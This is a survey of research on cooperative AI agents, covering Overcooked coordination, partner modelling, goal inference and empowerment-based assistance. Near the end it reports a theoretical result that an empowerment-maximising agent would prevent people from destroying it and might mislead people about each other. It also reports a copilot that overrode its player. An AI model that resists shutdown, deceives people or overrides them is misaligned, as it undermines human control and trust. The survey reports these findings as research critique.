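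Later researchers automated the search for failures. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters features such as the agents' starting positions and keeps the changes that hurt performance most. Researchers began running similar tests on goal-inferring robots earlier. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) searched for combinations of surroundings and human actions that made two such systems fail. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) made the search more efficient by predicting the outcome of each scenario before simulating it, and they reproduced some of the failures in the real world. An unrestricted search is less useful in a cooperative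 game, because it can always find a partner who blocks the serving counter.

### How many kinds of partner to expect

Preparing for more kinds of partner usually has drawbacks. An inferring agent that allows for more goals or more erratic behaviour takes longer to work out what an ordinary person wants. A trained agent must split its training among more partners, and where their habits conflict, as with heads and tails, no single opening move suits them all. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) suggests that agents built for a broad range of partners, including uncooperative ones, may do less well where each cook must keep to a precise role.

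Suppose designers can choose between two agents:

| | Score with ordinary partners | Score with unusual partners |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent | 200 | 20 |
| Broad agent | 180 | 100 |
| Best response to that partner | 200 | 120 |

If a share u of partners are unusual, the specialised agent averages 200 − 180u and the broad agent averages 180 − 80u. The broad agent does better on average only when more than one fifth of partners are unusual.

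Designers who don't know u can instead compare agents by regret, the shortfall from the best response to each partner. The specialised agent's worst regret is 100 and the broad agent's is 20. Regret is zero with a cook who blocks the counter, because no agent can do well with that partner, so the cook doesn't determine the choice of agent as it could if designers planned for the lowest possible score. *ROTATE* (2025) trains agents to minimise their worst regret across competent partners only. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train the agent against the most difficult mixture of partners instead of a fixed one, and report that it was more robust than self-play or ordinary best-response training.

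However, an agent that minimises its worst regret would choose the broad option even if only one partner in a thousand were unusual, giving up 20 points in almost every game. That may be worthwhile if failure would injure someone, but probably not if it would only delay a soup. An agent that starts with ordinary expectations and becomes more cautious when its predictions fail can avoid some of this loss, as Fisac and colleagues' drone did.

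### Comparing the two kinds of failure

Existing tests don't show which approach fails worse, because each mostly checks for the weaknesses of one kind of agent. In a fair experiment, researchers would build an inferring agent and a population-trained agent from the same list of partner goals and habits, then adjust both until they performed equally well with ordinary partners. Otherwise, one agent could look more robust just because its designers had given up more of that performance.

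Both agents would then face three kinds of surprise, separately and in increasing doses:

- a partner whose goal was on neither agent's list;
- a partner with a familiar goal and an unfamiliar habit, such as always taking the longer route;
- a kitchen in an unfamiliar state, such as one with plates on every counter.

The main measure would be regret, calculated from what the partner values, so an agent that made soup for someone who wanted salad would score poorly. The researchers would also record how long each agent took to recover after the partner corrected it. They would include a version of the inferring agent with a "none of these" hypothesis to show how much of the regret comes from misplaced confidence.

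*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) already reports Overcooked results separately for performance within the training range and for simulated partners with unfamiliar styles, but it compares only training methods. People could also take part in the new experiment, privately paid to pursue goals that neither agent had encountered.

If the inferring agent lost more when the goal was missing, and the trained agent lost more when the kitchen was in disarray, designers would need to know how often each happens. They couldn't learn this from a laboratory study, because the experimenters decide how many surprises to include. They would need records of many people using such agents in everyday life.

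## Whether trained agents form a model of their partner anyway

An agent that trains on a population of partners may learn to infer a partner's preferences if it has a memory, even though no component explicitly represents what it has inferred. "No partner model" would then describe only the agent's design. When we compare such agents with agents designed to infer preferences, we therefore can't assume that the two work differently.

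### Why practice with many partners rewards inference

Suppose half the partners in a population walk clockwise round the ring on nine laps in ten, and the other half walk anticlockwise just as often. As before, matching the partner's direction earns 10 per lap. An agent without a memory can only guess, so it averages 5. After one clockwise lap, there is a 90 per cent chance that the partner is the clockwise kind. The chance that the next lap is also clockwise is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so an agent that remembers the last lap and copies it averages 8.2. Training strengthens whatever earns more, so it favours copying, although nobody told the agent that there were two kinds of partner.

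The same reasoning holds for any population. After a history of play h, the best action a is the one that maximises

sum over σ of P(σ | h) × Q(h, a; σ),

where Q(h, a; σ) is the reward still to come with partner σ if the agent takes action a and then continues with its policy. Bayes' rule gives the first term:

P(σ | h) ∝ P(σ) × the probability that σ would have acted as the partner did.

This is the inverse planning calculation with whole partners in place of goals, and the prior is how often each partner appears in training. A policy that earns the highest average over the population therefore acts as if it held this belief. The network can do this without storing probabilities. In the ring, it only needs to track how many more clockwise than anticlockwise laps it has seen.

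The formula also implies that an agent gains no reward from telling apart two partners who call for the same actions. The agent's implied belief may therefore be much coarser than a full description of its partner.

### Evidence from simpler tasks

Researchers have checked this argument in tasks simple enough to have an exact Bayesian solution. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The details of each task changed every episode, so the networks had to learn how to adapt. After training, their predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact solution.

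The researchers also compared how the trained agent and the exact solution worked internally. They trained another network to translate the exact solution's internal state into the agent's, and the agent nearly always gave the same outputs from the translated state. Translation also worked in the other direction. In the simplest bandit task, the exact solution needs to store only how often each machine has and hasn't paid out, and the trained network's memory came to serve the same purpose.

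The internal states of untrained networks often matched those of the exact solution about as closely as the internal states of trained networks did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that this is because a network with a memory retains traces of its past inputs even when its weights are random, and a flexible enough translator can find the counts in those traces. Being able to read something from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

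Similar behaviour appears when agents must learn about another player. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) took networks that receive the history of play as input and trained them against a varied set of co-players. The networks learned to find a best response within a single episode, with no built-in assumptions about how the co-players learn. The agents were self-interested rather than teammates with a shared score, but they had the same incentive to identify the other player.

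An implicit belief about a partner has the same weakness as an explicit list of goals that is incomplete. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained in this way act in new situations as if they knew the probabilities. If a cook is making a salad and no training partner ever did, the agent will respond as though the cook were some mixture of its training partners. It can't recognize that the cook is unlike all of them unless training gives it a reason to learn how. The paper proposes changes to training that provide such a reason, and tests them on basic decision problems.

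### When training settles for a compromise

The argument describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, an agent trained with a whole population of partners may learn one fixed way of playing that works passably with all of them. This is much easier to learn than several strategies and a way of choosing between them.

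The paper illustrates this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or pass for 0. He then sees the true number. Each Alice has her own code, so Bob needs to remember what each letter meant the last time it appeared. If the numbers are equally likely and each has its own letter, a Bob that did this perfectly would average about 13 points.

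When there were few Alices, a single Bob trained with all of them did about as well as a system that chose between specialists. As the number of Alices grew, the single Bob fell behind. Greater variety made tracking its partner more useful but also harder to learn. The Minecraft assistants trained with PPO may have had a similar problem, since inferring the house would have helped them but they built almost nothing.

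### Cross Environment Co-Play

Jha and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they varied kitchens and partners together, and their agent's cross-play score collapsed. Zhang and colleagues made the combination work with a method called Cross Environment Co-Play:

1. Train eight agents by self-play, each in a wide range of generated kitchens. Keep early, middle and late copies of six of them as training partners, and hold back the other two for tests.
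2. Freeze the partners and train a new agent with them, again in generated kitchens.
3. While it trains, have the new agent predict the next state of the game as well as choose actions.

The agent's network compresses the history of play into a list of numbers, z. One part of the network chooses an action from z, and another predicts the next state from z and that action. Training maximises

J − λL,

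where J is the expected return, λ is a weight, and L is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the state that actually followed.

The next state depends on what the partner does, so the agent can't predict it well without anticipating the partner. If the partner is about to put an onion in a pot, the agent should predict one more onion in that pot. The agent also gets feedback on its predictions at every step, whereas soup deliveries are infrequent. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, cross-play scores clearly dropped.

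In a small foraging game, two players had to meet at one of two goals and stay there. The cross-environment self-play agent coped with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. When the goal locations and the partner were both new, it earned about half as much as the co-play agent. Varied environments did not prevent self-play from forming conventions in this game, so practice with other agents still helped.

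Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people and assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. One was the co-play agent, and the other five came from Fictitious Co-Play, a maximum-entropy population, CoMeDi, cross-environment self-play and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. The co-play agent scored significantly higher than all five, although it had never trained in either kitchen and all the others except the cross-environment self-play agent had. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

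These are strong results for an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the study left out two important competitors. E3T had outscored the cross-environment self-play agent when paired with people in Jha and colleagues' study, and GAMMA had improved on most of the populations it was applied to. By Zhang and colleagues' measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, the co-play agent's partners were about as diverse as a Fictitious Co-Play population and less diverse than CoMeDi's. So the agent's advantage probably came more from the varied kitchens and the prediction task than from the diversity of its partners.

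### Skill, but not values

To find out what the agent had learned about its partners, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from z whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy. Its accuracy was above chance and rose during the game, as expected if the agent was gathering evidence. A classifier given the self-play agent's internal state could not distinguish the copies.

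That difference fits the theory, because a self-play agent's partner is always at the same stage of training, so estimating skill doesn't increase its reward. The difference also makes it less likely that the classifier was only detecting traces that any network with a memory would hold. But the two agents differed both in their training partners and in whether they had the prediction task, so the comparison doesn't show which of these produced the skill estimate.

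The estimate carried over to people, at least roughly. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same classifiers to games from the human study, the participants classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately for people who scored well.

The agent treats skilled and unskilled partners differently. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot already has two onions, the right-hand pot has one, and the agent is carrying another. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer, right-hand pot, since it can rely on the partner to bring more. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to take its onion to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

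Zhang and colleagues checked whether this was typical by comparing the agent's choices in states it had visited with all three kinds of partner. They calculated how much information a partner's training stage gives about the agent's next action, which would be zero if the agent treated everyone alike. In all five original kitchens, the value was well above the level they got after shuffling the training-stage labels (p < 0.001). This shows that the agent adapts to its partner, but not that the skill information in z causes the change, since the agent could be reacting to something else in the partner's recent moves.

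Nothing in these tests suggests that the agent learns what its partner values. All the training partners earned the same team score, so there were no differences in values to learn, and the classifier's only labels were stages of training. Zhang and colleagues say that z captures broad skill rather than the intentions of a particular partner. An agent like this could even mistake a preference for incompetence, because a cook who prefers tomatoes and walks past the onions to get them is slow to fill the pot, as a novice would be.

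### Three ways to make the belief explicit

Other recent systems give the agent a separate estimate of its partner. They estimate different things, and their ablations, which remove one component at a time, are not equally informative.

TALENTS, the system in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, uses a network to summarise each stretch of recorded play in eight numbers, then groups the summaries into strategy clusters. For each cluster, it learns an adjustment that makes some actions more likely and others less. Its main ablation tested a mid-game change of partner. Both versions in that test had an explicit belief about the partner, so the test shows only that this belief must be able to shift.

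A second ablation varied the number of clusters. The agent scored 651 with a single cluster, which amounts to not identifying the partner, and 866 with 11. But it scored only 620 with four and 649 with 16, so identifying the partner's cluster didn't help when the number of clusters was wrong. TALENTS's policy takes in only the current observation and the partner's cluster, so the single-cluster agent had no memory of its partner. The ablation therefore compares an explicit belief about the partner with no belief, and doesn't test an implicit one.

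TBS, the agent in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, groups its training partners by how well they play together and trains a specialist for each group. During a game, one network trained on all the groups and several trained on one group each predict the partner's next job. TBS then uses the specialist for the group whose predictions have stayed closest to the general network's.

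TBS equalled or beat a single best-response agent in six of seven kitchens, and replacing either the grouping or the selection step lowered its average score. As in the signalling game, its advantage in Counter Circuit grew as the researchers increased the number of training partners from 5 to 75. TBS scored about the same with a list of 44 jobs, 11 jobs, or just the six basic actions. However, each specialist probably had as much practice as the single agent, so the specialists had more in total, and the tests used only artificial partners.

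Yang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between explicit and implicit beliefs, because their baseline already has a memory. In their burrito-making game, each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. A separate belief network predicts what the partner will do over the next few steps, what the partner tends to do in the longer run, and where the partner is now and will be up to 20 steps later. It learns only from these predictions, not from the reward. The policy receives a message from the belief network and learns from the reward how to use it.

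The table shows scores in the open kitchen. The better partner generator learns from what both cooks can see, so it produces more distinct training partners.

| Better partner generator | Predicts partner's actions | Predicts partner's location | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 163 |
| Yes | No | No | 182 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 183 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 211 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 213 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 249 |

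Explicit beliefs about the partner add about 67 points with the better training partners and about 20 with the ordinary ones. The smaller gain could be chance, given standard errors of 11 and 12. A separate estimate of the partner seems to help much more when the training partners differ in ways that are useful to estimate.

Yang and colleagues also silenced the belief message in a trained agent. Its actions barely changed while the partner was in view, changed more once the partner had moved out of sight, and changed less after a long absence, when any estimate would be out of date. Scores fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of view. This is good evidence that the agent uses the message, but the agent may need it less than these results suggest, because an agent trained without the message might have learned to make better use of its own memory.

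In a test with 66 people, the agent scored higher than agents trained with GAMMA and GOAT, another method that generates training partners. Participants also ranked it first most often. It has 28 per cent more parameters than those agents and takes 81 per cent longer to choose an action, about 2 milliseconds instead of 1. Training the belief network also requires records of the partner's true position and later actions, which are easy to get from a simulator but harder to collect in a real home.

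### Knowing what a partner is doing and ignoring it

An explicit belief helps only if the agent acts on it. Goel and colleagues found that agents built on language models often don't. The agent's planner chooses a skill that takes many steps, such as preparing rice. If the partner switches to the same job halfway through, the agent may recognise the change and continue anyway.

They measure this with the belief–action gap:

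decisions where the agent has identified its partner's skill but does something unhelpful ÷ all decisions where it has identified the skill.

"Unhelpful" means that the agent's skill duplicates the partner's or doesn't complement it, according to a table the researchers wrote in advance. The table is the same for every situation and always lists duplication as unhelpful, even though two cooks may sometimes benefit from sharing a job.

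BayesBeliefAgent, their remedy, uses the belief to decide when to interrupt a plan. It doesn't ask the language model what the partner is doing. Instead, it infers the partner's skill by inverse planning, using its own low-level controller to predict how a cook would carry out each skill. It replans in the middle of a skill if all of these conditions hold:

- the partner's recent actions had a probability below 0.04 under the skill it thought most likely;
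- that estimate had stayed the same for three updates and had a probability of at least 0.65;
- it hadn't interrupted itself in the last six steps.

The agent checks for a contradiction before it updates its belief. Otherwise, the belief could shift to a skill that explained the surprising action, and the agent would miss the contradiction.

BayesBeliefAgent, which builds on the language-model planner ProAgent, identified its partner's skill 79 per cent of the time in the open kitchen, compared with 78 per cent for ProAgent. But its gap was 0.20, compared with ProAgent's 0.41. In the ring-shaped kitchen, both were right 71 per cent of the time, with gaps of 0.28 and 0.38. BayesBeliefAgent therefore improved on ProAgent almost entirely by using the same knowledge better.

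The next table shows average rewards with artificial partners that liked or disliked particular jobs. Both language-model agents used GPT-4o.

| Kitchen | Jobs the partners had preferences about | ProAgent | BayesBeliefAgent | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Plating and washing | 732 | 1,533 | 1,189 | 1,212 |
| Open | Chopping and cooking rice | 388 | 337 | 360 | 398 |
| Open | Fetching ingredients | 549 | 1,420 | 692 | 1,101 |
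| Ring | Plating and washing | 313 | 663 | 1,124 | 1,019 |
| Ring | Chopping and cooking rice | 161 | 231 | 649 | 935 |
| Ring | Fetching ingredients | 271 | 506 | 864 | 1,237 |

BayesBeliefAgent beat ProAgent in five of the six settings. The two agents trained by reinforcement learning scored far higher in the ring, where better use of the belief couldn't make up for a weak planner. In Forced Coordination, no agent did well, and the language-model agents scored close to zero.

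Goel and colleagues tested two uses of the belief, describing it to the planner and using it to trigger interruptions, both separately and together. In the first setting in the table, the agent scored 1,080 with neither, 1,190 with the description alone, 1,405 with interruptions alone and 1,533 with both. Describing the partner's behavior to the language model was much less effective than interrupting the model to make it replan. The results in the ring were noisier, and in one setting there the agent scored highest without the belief.

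They also compared different triggers for replanning, again in the first setting:

| What makes the agent replan | Replans per game | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The partner contradicts its belief | 2 | 1,533 |
| Ten steps have passed | 43 | 1,490 |
| A second language model recommends it | 119 | 1,480 |
| The partner finishes a job or picks up a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |

The rewards are nearly the same, so the benefit of the belief here is that it saves computation. An agent that could replan with little computation would gain little from knowing exactly when to do it, and in the second setting, replanning every ten steps scored higher than BayesBeliefAgent, 515 to 337. Goel and colleagues have not yet tested the agent with people, and frequent changes of plan might be more of a problem for them than for an artificial cook.

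Agents trained from reward are less prone to this gap because the reward encourages them to keep information about a partner only if it improves their actions. However, it is hard to tell what information they have kept.

### What a separate model adds

The clearest benefit of an explicit model is that people can inspect it. A designer can look at Yang and colleagues' agent and see its estimate of where its partner is. To learn what the co-play agent had encoded about skill, Zhang and colleagues had to suspect that it tracked skill, collect labelled examples and train a classifier. This method could have missed anything they didn't think to look for.

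An explicit belief is also easier to correct. If a cook says, "I'm getting a dish, not an onion," a system like BayesBeliefAgent can directly raise the probability that the cook is getting a dish, then replan. In a trained network, the same information may be spread over hundreds of numbers that also encode other things, so there is no obvious way to update it from the cook's remark unless the agent has trained with such remarks.

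The range of training mattered more for transfer than the form of the belief. The co-play agent, whose knowledge of its partner is implicit, works in kitchens it has never seen, while Yang and colleagues train their belief networks separately for each kitchen. This weakens the argument that explicit beliefs transfer better. Explicit beliefs can still carry over, since Goel and colleagues could replace GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 and keep the same belief calculation, and a belief about which soup someone wants should remain useful in a new kitchen.

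Separate training has clearer advantages. A belief network can learn from every move a partner makes, even in recordings without rewards, and training the policy can't distort the belief. AssistanceZero also gained from learning prediction and action separately. However, the co-play agent gets much of this benefit from an extra prediction task, without a separate belief. An explicit estimate can even hurt in the long run, as it did in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

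The costs are extra computation, labelled data about partners, and often a fixed list of skills or strategies that may leave out what the next partner does. To find out whether a separate model is worth these costs, researchers would need to train three agents with the same partners, the same amount of memory and networks of the same size:

- one that learns only from the reward;
- one that also learns to predict its partner, but whose policy never receives the predictions;
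- one whose policy receives predictions from a separate belief network.

If the second agent beat the first, prediction would be useful as a training exercise. The agent would need an explicit belief to play well only if the third also beat the second. The second and third agents should learn from the same records of their partners, because otherwise the third could win by having better data.

To test how the third agent uses its belief, the researchers could then give it the belief it had formed with an expert while it played with a novice. If it left the second pot for the novice to fill, the belief would be guiding its actions. This is a fairer test than removing the belief, because the policy would still receive the kind of input it had learned to use. The same test could work on the co-play agent if the researchers changed only the part of z that the classifier uses to infer skill.

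## When help requires knowing what the person values

An agent can track a person's skill and predict their next move without learning what they value. Whether it also needs to know their values depends on the choices available to it.

Suppose the agent can fetch either a pot or an ingredient. The cook needs a pot for any soup, so the pot is always worth 5. The ingredient is worth 10 if it suits the soup the cook wants and −10 if it doesn't. If the agent's guess about the soup is right with probability p, the ingredient is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, on average. That is more than 5 only when p is above 0.75. An agent that is 70 per cent sure of its guess should fetch the pot, even though the guess is probably right.

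### When learning the goal would change the action

Let Q(a, θ) be the value of action a to a person whose goal is θ, and b(θ) the probability the agent gives to that goal. The most the agent can gain by learning θ before it acts is

[sum over θ of b(θ) × max over a of Q(a, θ)] − [max over a of the sum over θ of b(θ) × Q(a, θ)].

The first bracket is what the agent would earn on average if it knew the goal, and the second is what it would earn on average from the best single action, a\*, if it didn't. The difference is the average amount by which a\* falls short of the best action for each goal. No shortfall can be negative, so the average is zero only if a\* is the best action under every goal the agent considers possible. Learning what someone values therefore helps only when no single action is best for all of those goals.

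With two possible soups, knowing the right one is worth 5 to the agent as long as p is at most 0.75. Above that, it is worth 20(1 − p), which falls to zero as the agent becomes certain. Weak evidence can be worthless because it may not change what the agent does. If the agent starts at 50 per cent and a clue makes it 70 per cent sure of one soup or the other, it will still fetch the pot. A clue that makes it 90 per cent sure is worth 3, because fetching the ingredient is then worth 8 on average, compared with 5 for the pot.

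The threshold also depends on how easily people can undo a mistake. If the cook can put a wrong ingredient back, so that the penalty for a wrong guess is 2 instead of 10, the agent should act on its guess once it is about 58 per cent sure.

The pot is a safe choice only for some goals, since a cook who wants a salad has no use for it. An agent that never infers goals still relies on somebody's judgement about what most people would find useful.

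### Opening doors instead of guessing

Much everyday help is like fetching the pot. Someone carrying a heavy tray benefits from an open door wherever they are going. An agent that could recognise such helpful actions directly would not need a list of possible goals, so it could not become confident in the wrong goal.

Empowerment is an attempt to measure this kind of help. It is the influence that a person's actions have on future states. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use the standard definition for a person in state s:

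E(s) = max over ways of choosing actions of I(A; Sₜ | s).

Here A is a sequence of the person's actions, Sₜ is the state that follows, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing A improves a prediction of Sₜ. If nothing happens by chance, E(s) is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach.

In their example, a robot controls four doors. The person can't fit through door A, and doors C and D lead to the same place. If the person could otherwise only stay put, opening B and C raises the number of reachable places from one to three, and the person's empowerment from 0 to about 1.6 bits. Opening A and D as well adds nothing.

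Du and colleagues also argue that even certainty about a person's goal doesn't settle how best to help. A robot that knows someone wants to get down a blocked corridor could carry them or clear the way. Empowerment favours clearing the way, which leaves the person in control.

Their assistant receives its ordinary reward plus c × E(s), where E(s) is the person's empowerment and c sets its weight. They compared an empowering assistant with one that inferred the person's goal, on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, and the average number of steps in successful trials.

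| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Steps | Trapped in the centre | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

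Goal inference works better than empowerment when the list of possible goals is short and correct. When the list is long or wrong, the assistant sometimes puts a block on the true goal. The person then waits beside the block, the assistant learns nothing more, and neither of them moves again. This is partly a weakness of the particular inference method, which doesn't use the strong evidence that waiting gives about where the person wants to go. Empowerment avoids this deadlock without needing that evidence, but it takes extra steps.

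Du and colleagues then tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A copilot that couldn't see the site shared the controls. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute, so they gave the copilot a bonus based on a substitute, the spread of final positions after ten randomly steered flights. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with a copilot that received this bonus and 17 per cent with one that didn't (p < 0.0001). With the bonus, the copilot learned to keep the craft stable, which helps wherever the player wants to land. However, neither copilot explicitly inferred the landing site, so the study doesn't show that empowerment beats goal inference with real people.

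### The successor-representation method

Counting reachable states becomes impractical in larger environments. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead estimate influence from experience. Their objective is effective empowerment:

E(π_H, π_R) = expected sum over t of γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ).

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the assistant, aₜ is the human's action at step t, and s⁺ is a randomly chosen later state, with nearer states more likely. "Effective" means the measure uses what the person actually does rather than the most influential thing they could do.

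Suppose a person is equally likely to go left or right. If each choice leads to a different room, the action carries one bit of information about the future. If the person ends up in the wrong room one time in ten, the action carries 0.53 bits. If a block forces them into the same room either way, it carries none. But the measure is also zero for a cook who always goes for the tomatoes, however many options are open, because their action never varies. The measure therefore makes most sense as an average over people with different goals.

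The assistant learns as follows:

1. It plays with the human, recording both players' actions and the states that follow.
2. One network learns to match each situation and both players' actions to the states that really came later. A second learns to do this without seeing the human's action.
3. The difference between the two networks' scores estimates how much the human's action changed the probability of the state that followed.
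4. The assistant receives this difference as its reward, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to make it larger.

The networks compress states into lists of numbers that encode what is likely to happen next, known as successor representations.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between this objective and what people want. If J is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

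√E ≤ (β/e) × J,

where e is about 2.72. The theorem assumes that:

- the person is Boltzmann-rational, with rationality β;
- their possible reward functions are uniformly distributed, so that no state is more likely than any other to be the one they want;
- they can eventually reach every state;
- γ is close enough to 1, so that the distant future counts.

In the proof, a person's current action eventually stops affecting the state directly, so it can predict the distant state only by revealing their goal. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions reveal little if every option earns them almost no reward. So if their actions predict the distant future well, their reward can't be very low.

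Rearranged, the theorem gives a lower bound on the person's average reward, J ≥ (e/β)√E. If β is 10, raising E from 0.25 to 1 raises the bound from 0.14 to 0.27. The actual average could still fall, say from 0.6 to 0.4, because the theorem gives only a lower bound. The bound also applies to reward averaged over every conceivable goal, so it doesn't guarantee any particular cook a minimum reward. And the proof assumes that where the person is now doesn't affect the distant future, which excludes irreversible choices such as putting onions in a pot of tomato soup.

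### Overcooked without the scoring rule

Myers and colleagues tested the method in three Overcooked kitchens, with a human proxy as the assistant's partner. The comparison included AvE and a method that learns a reward function from the partner's behaviour.

| Layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
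| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment scored highest in all three kitchens, even though the assistant never received the game's score as a reward. But the reward-inference assistant it was compared with did no better than random actions in Coordination Ring, about the same in Asymmetric Advantages, and much worse in Cramped Room, so the comparison is a poor test of what inference can do. AssistanceZero shows that inference can work in a stronger system. The kitchen experiment also involved no real people.

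At one point in Coordination Ring, a pot at the top of the kitchen was nearly full and another was empty. The agent helped by waiting for its partner to put an onion in the empty pot, then adding one too. Filling the nearly full pot might have produced soup sooner, but following the partner gave the partner's choice more influence.

### Goals that close off options

The main objection is that people often want things that leave them with fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason. Similarly, in the kitchen, putting tomatoes in an empty pot means it can become only one of the two soups. In Lunar Lander, when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered,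 because landing ends the flight.

One reply is to keep the weight small, as in the study with people. This works when designers can tune the weight on a known task, but a small weight doesn't help an assistant recognize when a person would gladly give up an option. Effective empowerment goes a little further by ignoring options that people never use, but it still rewards the assistant for a person's influence on the future, whether or not the person likes the result.

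Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give a more thorough reply, which is to measure how well people can attain possible goals. For each goal g, they define C(g) as the probability that a person who pursued g would reach it, discounted for delay. The person's power is

log₂ [sum over g of C(g)²].

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. If a person has a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals, the squares add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as for one goal they are certain to reach.

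The calculation allows for human error, so more options are not always better. For someone with a rationality of β = 2, the agent would offer about six choices, because a longer menu would lead to too many mistakes. It would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. If people give the wrong order one time in ten and each step of delay carries a 1 per cent penalty, it would ask once and then obey. Refusing for ever would reduce the person's power, because they could never reach the goal they ordered. By this reasoning, an assistant might ask the couple whether they were sure about having a child, but it shouldn't stop them.

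This answer is better, but it has awkward consequences. Heitzig and Potham find that the agent would usually prevent people from destroying it, since they would permanently lose its help. They also expect it might mislead people about one another's behaviour when false beliefs would help them coordinate. These results come from small theoretical examples, and no experiment has yet tested the method.

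The agent also needs a model of how people with each goal would behave, and inverse planning uses the same kind of model to infer goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the agent gives more weight to goals the person probably has. That would reduce the conflict with goals that close off options, but it would require the agent to infer the person's goals after all.

An assistant must also decide whose options count. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 random grids. Compared with an assistant that moved at random, one that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 56 per cent of grids, depending on what the assistant could do. One that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49 to 96 per cent. The figure was highest when the assistant could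 freeze the bystander, apparently because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. Giving the bystander's empowerment equal weight reduced the harm but lowered the user's reward.

### Language-model assistants

People now ask language-model assistants for help with a much wider range of goals than arise in a kitchen. These assistants learn a lot about people in general from human writing, so it is unclear what they gain from a separate model of the individual user.

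*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent whose only job is to model the user. After each session, the second agent summarises what the user wanted and updates a profile. If the user later asks for "a web scraper", the coding agent can ask the second agent which software library the user usually prefers.

They tested it on 500 software problems with vague instructions. A language model simulated the users, following 15 profiles drawn from recorded sessions with real developers. With Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, the agent solved 59.7 per cent of the problems when it had a model of the user and 18.1 per cent when it didn't. On another benchmark, which also had vague instructions but no history to learn from, the figures were 63.4 and 51.9 per cent.

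Agents that searched the past conversations themselves did worse than the agent with a user model in every comparison. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching lowered the success rate from 18.7 to 14.4 per cent. In a smaller trial, a single agent that handled both the coding and the user modelling solved 27 per cent of the tasks.

However, the gain may have little to do with values. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if the code passes its tests, whether or not the user likes the style. Some simulated users answered only one question or refused to reply to an agent that asked too many. Much of the advantage probably came from knowing how to get the missing details from a particular user.

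Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers fully or partly accepted 86 per cent of its 174 suggestions. This suggests that the profiles were useful, but the study had no control group, so it doesn't show that they improved the developers' work.

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) studied preferences about the help itself, such as wanting short answers or several options to choose from. Each of 100 simulated users worked through 20 problems from each of five test sets. Assistants that kept notes on the user's preferences generally solved more problems in fewer turns. One small model got slightly worse with the notes, until the researchers trained it to write better ones. The simulated users ignored any information that came in a form they disliked, so preferences matter more in this benchmark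 than they might to real people. In a study with 19 people, though, the assistant that kept notes also needed fewer turns by the third session.

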